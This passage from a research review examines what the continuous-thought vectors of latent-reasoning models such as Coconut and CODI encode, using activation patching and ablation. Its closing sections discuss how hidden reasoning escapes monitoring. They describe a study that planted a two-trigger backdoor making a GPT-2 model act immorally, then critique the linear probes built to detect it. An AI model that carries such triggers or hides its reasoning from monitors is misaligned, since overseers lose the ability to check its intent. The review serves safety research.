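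Aswal and colleagues conclude that readable patterns do not establish how these models reason. The controls rule out the claim that the patterns arise only when a model feeds its hidden states back. The vectors could still hold intermediate results, since a placeholder model could compute results in parallel and store them at its extra positions, as the tree network does for parity. The researchers had to intervene to find out whether a model uses what the vectors hold.

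### Interventions on the vectors

In one experiment, Aswal and colleagues ran a model on a different question and restored hidden states from the original run, a form of activation patching. They measured how much of the original output came back:

recovery = 1 − D_restored / D_changed,

where D is the divergence from the original output probabilities, with and without the restored states. On ProsQA, restoring the states at the question's positions brought back about 90% in GPT-2 Coconut, and restoring the continuous thoughts brought back nothing. On GSM8K, restoring all the continuous thoughts together worked best for both Coconut and CODI, even though the question in the text was still the wrong one.

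In Llama, restoring Coconut's continuous thoughts on GSM8K had almost no effect, although removing them cut accuracy from 33% to 12%. The vectors may be necessary but not sufficient, if the model combines them with numbers from the question.

Aswal and colleagues then looked for the directions in which a small change to a continuous thought affects the loss most. In GPT-2 Coconut, about 12 of the 768 dimensions account for 95% of the squared gradients on ProsQA, and about 127 do on GSM8K. Deleting the component in these dimensions lowered accuracy on GSM8K, while deleting a random component of the same size did not. On ProsQA, deletion made no difference, but amplifying the component up to 100 times changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. The researchers infer that models use continuous thoughts to varying degrees, so dividing them into used and unused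 is too crude. However, amplifying the component 100 times creates a state that never occurs in normal operation, so although the experiment shows that the vectors can disturb the answer, it doesn't establish that they normally contribute to it.

In GPT-2, they measured 51 to 64 sensitive directions at the positions where results are readable and 13 to 18 at the positions in between. CODI's alternation therefore appears in the vectors' effect on the answer as well as in the decoded tokens, which makes it look less accidental.

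### Which vectors affect which

Li and colleagues took Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B, replaced one of the six continuous-thought vectors at a time with zeros, and let the model recompute the later ones. In several models, this changed roughly 10–20% or more of the answers on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it usually changed fewer than 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. In several cases, replacing a vector in the middle of the sequence had the largest effect.

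To trace the influence of one vector on later computation, they set vector t to zero, stopped the model after vector s, and compared its probabilities for the correct answer's tokens with those from an undisturbed run:

W_{t,s} = average over questions and answer tokens of D_KL(p_undisturbed ‖ p_disturbed)

They did the same for models that write out their steps, using the hidden state at the end of each step. In these models, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps, compared with a third if influence were spread evenly over the 15 possible pairs. Continuous thoughts depended much less on their neighbours. In Coconut, the strongest link from an early vector often went straight to the last one, while CODI's links varied more between models.

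This counts against the idea that each continuous thought replaces one written step and passes its result to the next. But the effect behind a link in W does not necessarily pass through the later vector. If the answer tokens can attend to all the earlier vectors, as they do in normal operation, disturbing vector 1 could change the answer directly and still be counted as an influence on vector 6.

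Li and colleagues also tested whether the vectors continue to support both possible answers. They used yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different attempts, and measured the probability of the less likely answer, min(p_yes, p_no), after each continuous thought. One answer dominated the model's own output probabilities from early on, but a probe gave both answers substantial probability until the last vector. The researchers suggest that the output settles on an answer before the underlying state does. However, a probe that found no information about the answer would also give each option about 50%, so the high values could reflect a lack of information rather than two competing answers.

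### Sources of the disagreement

Much of the variation in how strongly answers depend on the continuous thoughts comes from the task. Arithmetic answers depend on them far more than answers to ProsQA or CommonsenseQA do, even within single studies that use the same methods. Hao and colleagues based their search account on ProsQA, where GPT-2 Coconut barely depends on its continuous thoughts.

Removing all the continuous thoughts changed 10.7% of answers in Chang and colleagues' experiments. In Aswal and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, it changed whether the answer was correct in 25–31% of problems for Coconut and CODI, so at least that share of answers changed. Model size may explain the difference. Aswal and colleagues' models had at most about a billion parameters, while Chang and colleagues' had 3 to 8 billion, and Li and colleagues also found larger models less sensitive. The comparison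 is rough because Chang and colleagues don't name the model behind their intervention results.

Neither factor settles the dispute over what the vectors mean, because the two sides use different standards of evidence. Both find intermediate results in the vectors and can change the model's answers by editing them. Chang and colleagues count this as evidence of reasoning steps, while Aswal and colleagues also require that the patterns be absent from suitable controls and that the model depend on them. The second standard is safer because the controls often showed the same patterns.

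A sharper experiment would replace only some of the vectors and test for a specific wrong answer. In the company problem, researchers could replace the vectors that hold the 180 promotions with those from a problem in which 35% got a promotion and 20% a bonus. That problem has 210 promotions and the answer 270. If the model uses the stored result, it should compute 600 − (210 + 60) = 330, which is the answer to neither problem. Chang and colleagues inserted all the vectors at once, which cannot give this kind of evidence.

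### Checking a model without its written reasoning

Developers and outside testers can read a model's written steps for signs of deception or harmful intent, though the steps are not always reliable. Aswal and colleagues cite studies in which written reasons misrepresented what had produced the answer, or in which individual steps hardly affected it. Internalization removes the written steps altogether. This matters little for a multiplication problem like 8331 × 5015, because anyone can check the product, but the quality of advice or of a decision is harder to judge from the output alone.

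Limited depth keeps some reasoning readable, because a model has to write down part of any calculation it can't finish in one pass. Training can increase how much a model calculates in a pass. Stepwise internalization taught Bai and colleagues' network to multiply where direct training had failed, so a model's poor performance without written steps doesn't prove that it can't learn to do the same work unseen. Continuous thoughts allow even longer unwritten calculations, because each one adds another pass.

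Decoding the vectors into words is not a reliable substitute for written steps. A monitor that decoded the mixed-stage Llama model's vectors would detect intermediate results at only 9% of positions, although the model solves half the problems. In other models, it would detect plausible results that might have no effect on the answer.

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tried to detect harmful reasoning without translating it into words. He trained a GPT-2 Coconut model on 10,000 short stories about social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning written by GPT-4o. He used two artificial trigger words, an arming trigger and a release trigger. The arming trigger came with immoral reasoning in training, but the model was meant to act immorally only when the release trigger was also present. GPT-4o judged the model's actions on 1,000 test stories as follows.

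| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral actions at test time |
|---|---|---|
| none | moral | 94.2% |
| arming only | immoral | 91.7% |
| release only | moral | 93.8% |
| both | immoral | 12.4% |

The armed model therefore behaves almost normally until the release trigger appears. Ramjee fitted a linear probe at each of six continuous thoughts to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. He then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither trigger, since the model acts nearly the same on both. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

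| Continuous thought | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe (%) | 89.4 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 64.8 | 58.3 |

Ramjee concludes that the model plans the harmful action early and then suppresses it, and that monitors should watch the first continuous thoughts. But in both comparisons, the prompts the probe should flag contain the arming trigger and the others don't. The probe could succeed by detecting that word, whose trace might fade from one vector to the next. A network could also behave this way without any harmful plan, by storing the arming trigger and acting on it only if the second trigger is present. A third trigger with no effect on behaviour would be a useful control. If probes could detect it just as well, the results would be weak evidence of harmful reasoning.

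The model may also have written part of its reasoning before it acted. Training replaced five written steps with ten continuous thoughts, but Ramjee tested the model with six, the number used at the stage where two written steps remain. About 30% of the later training examples came from earlier stages, which kept some written steps.

Ramjee notes that he studied one small model with a planted backdoor, and that harmful reasoning that arises on its own may look different. His probes also needed thousands of labelled examples, which a developer would not have for an unknown kind of misbehaviour. Even their best accuracy would be too low for routine monitoring. If one prompt in a thousand put the model in the armed state, and the probe had equal false-positive and false-negative rates, it would raise more than 100 false alarms for every case it caught.
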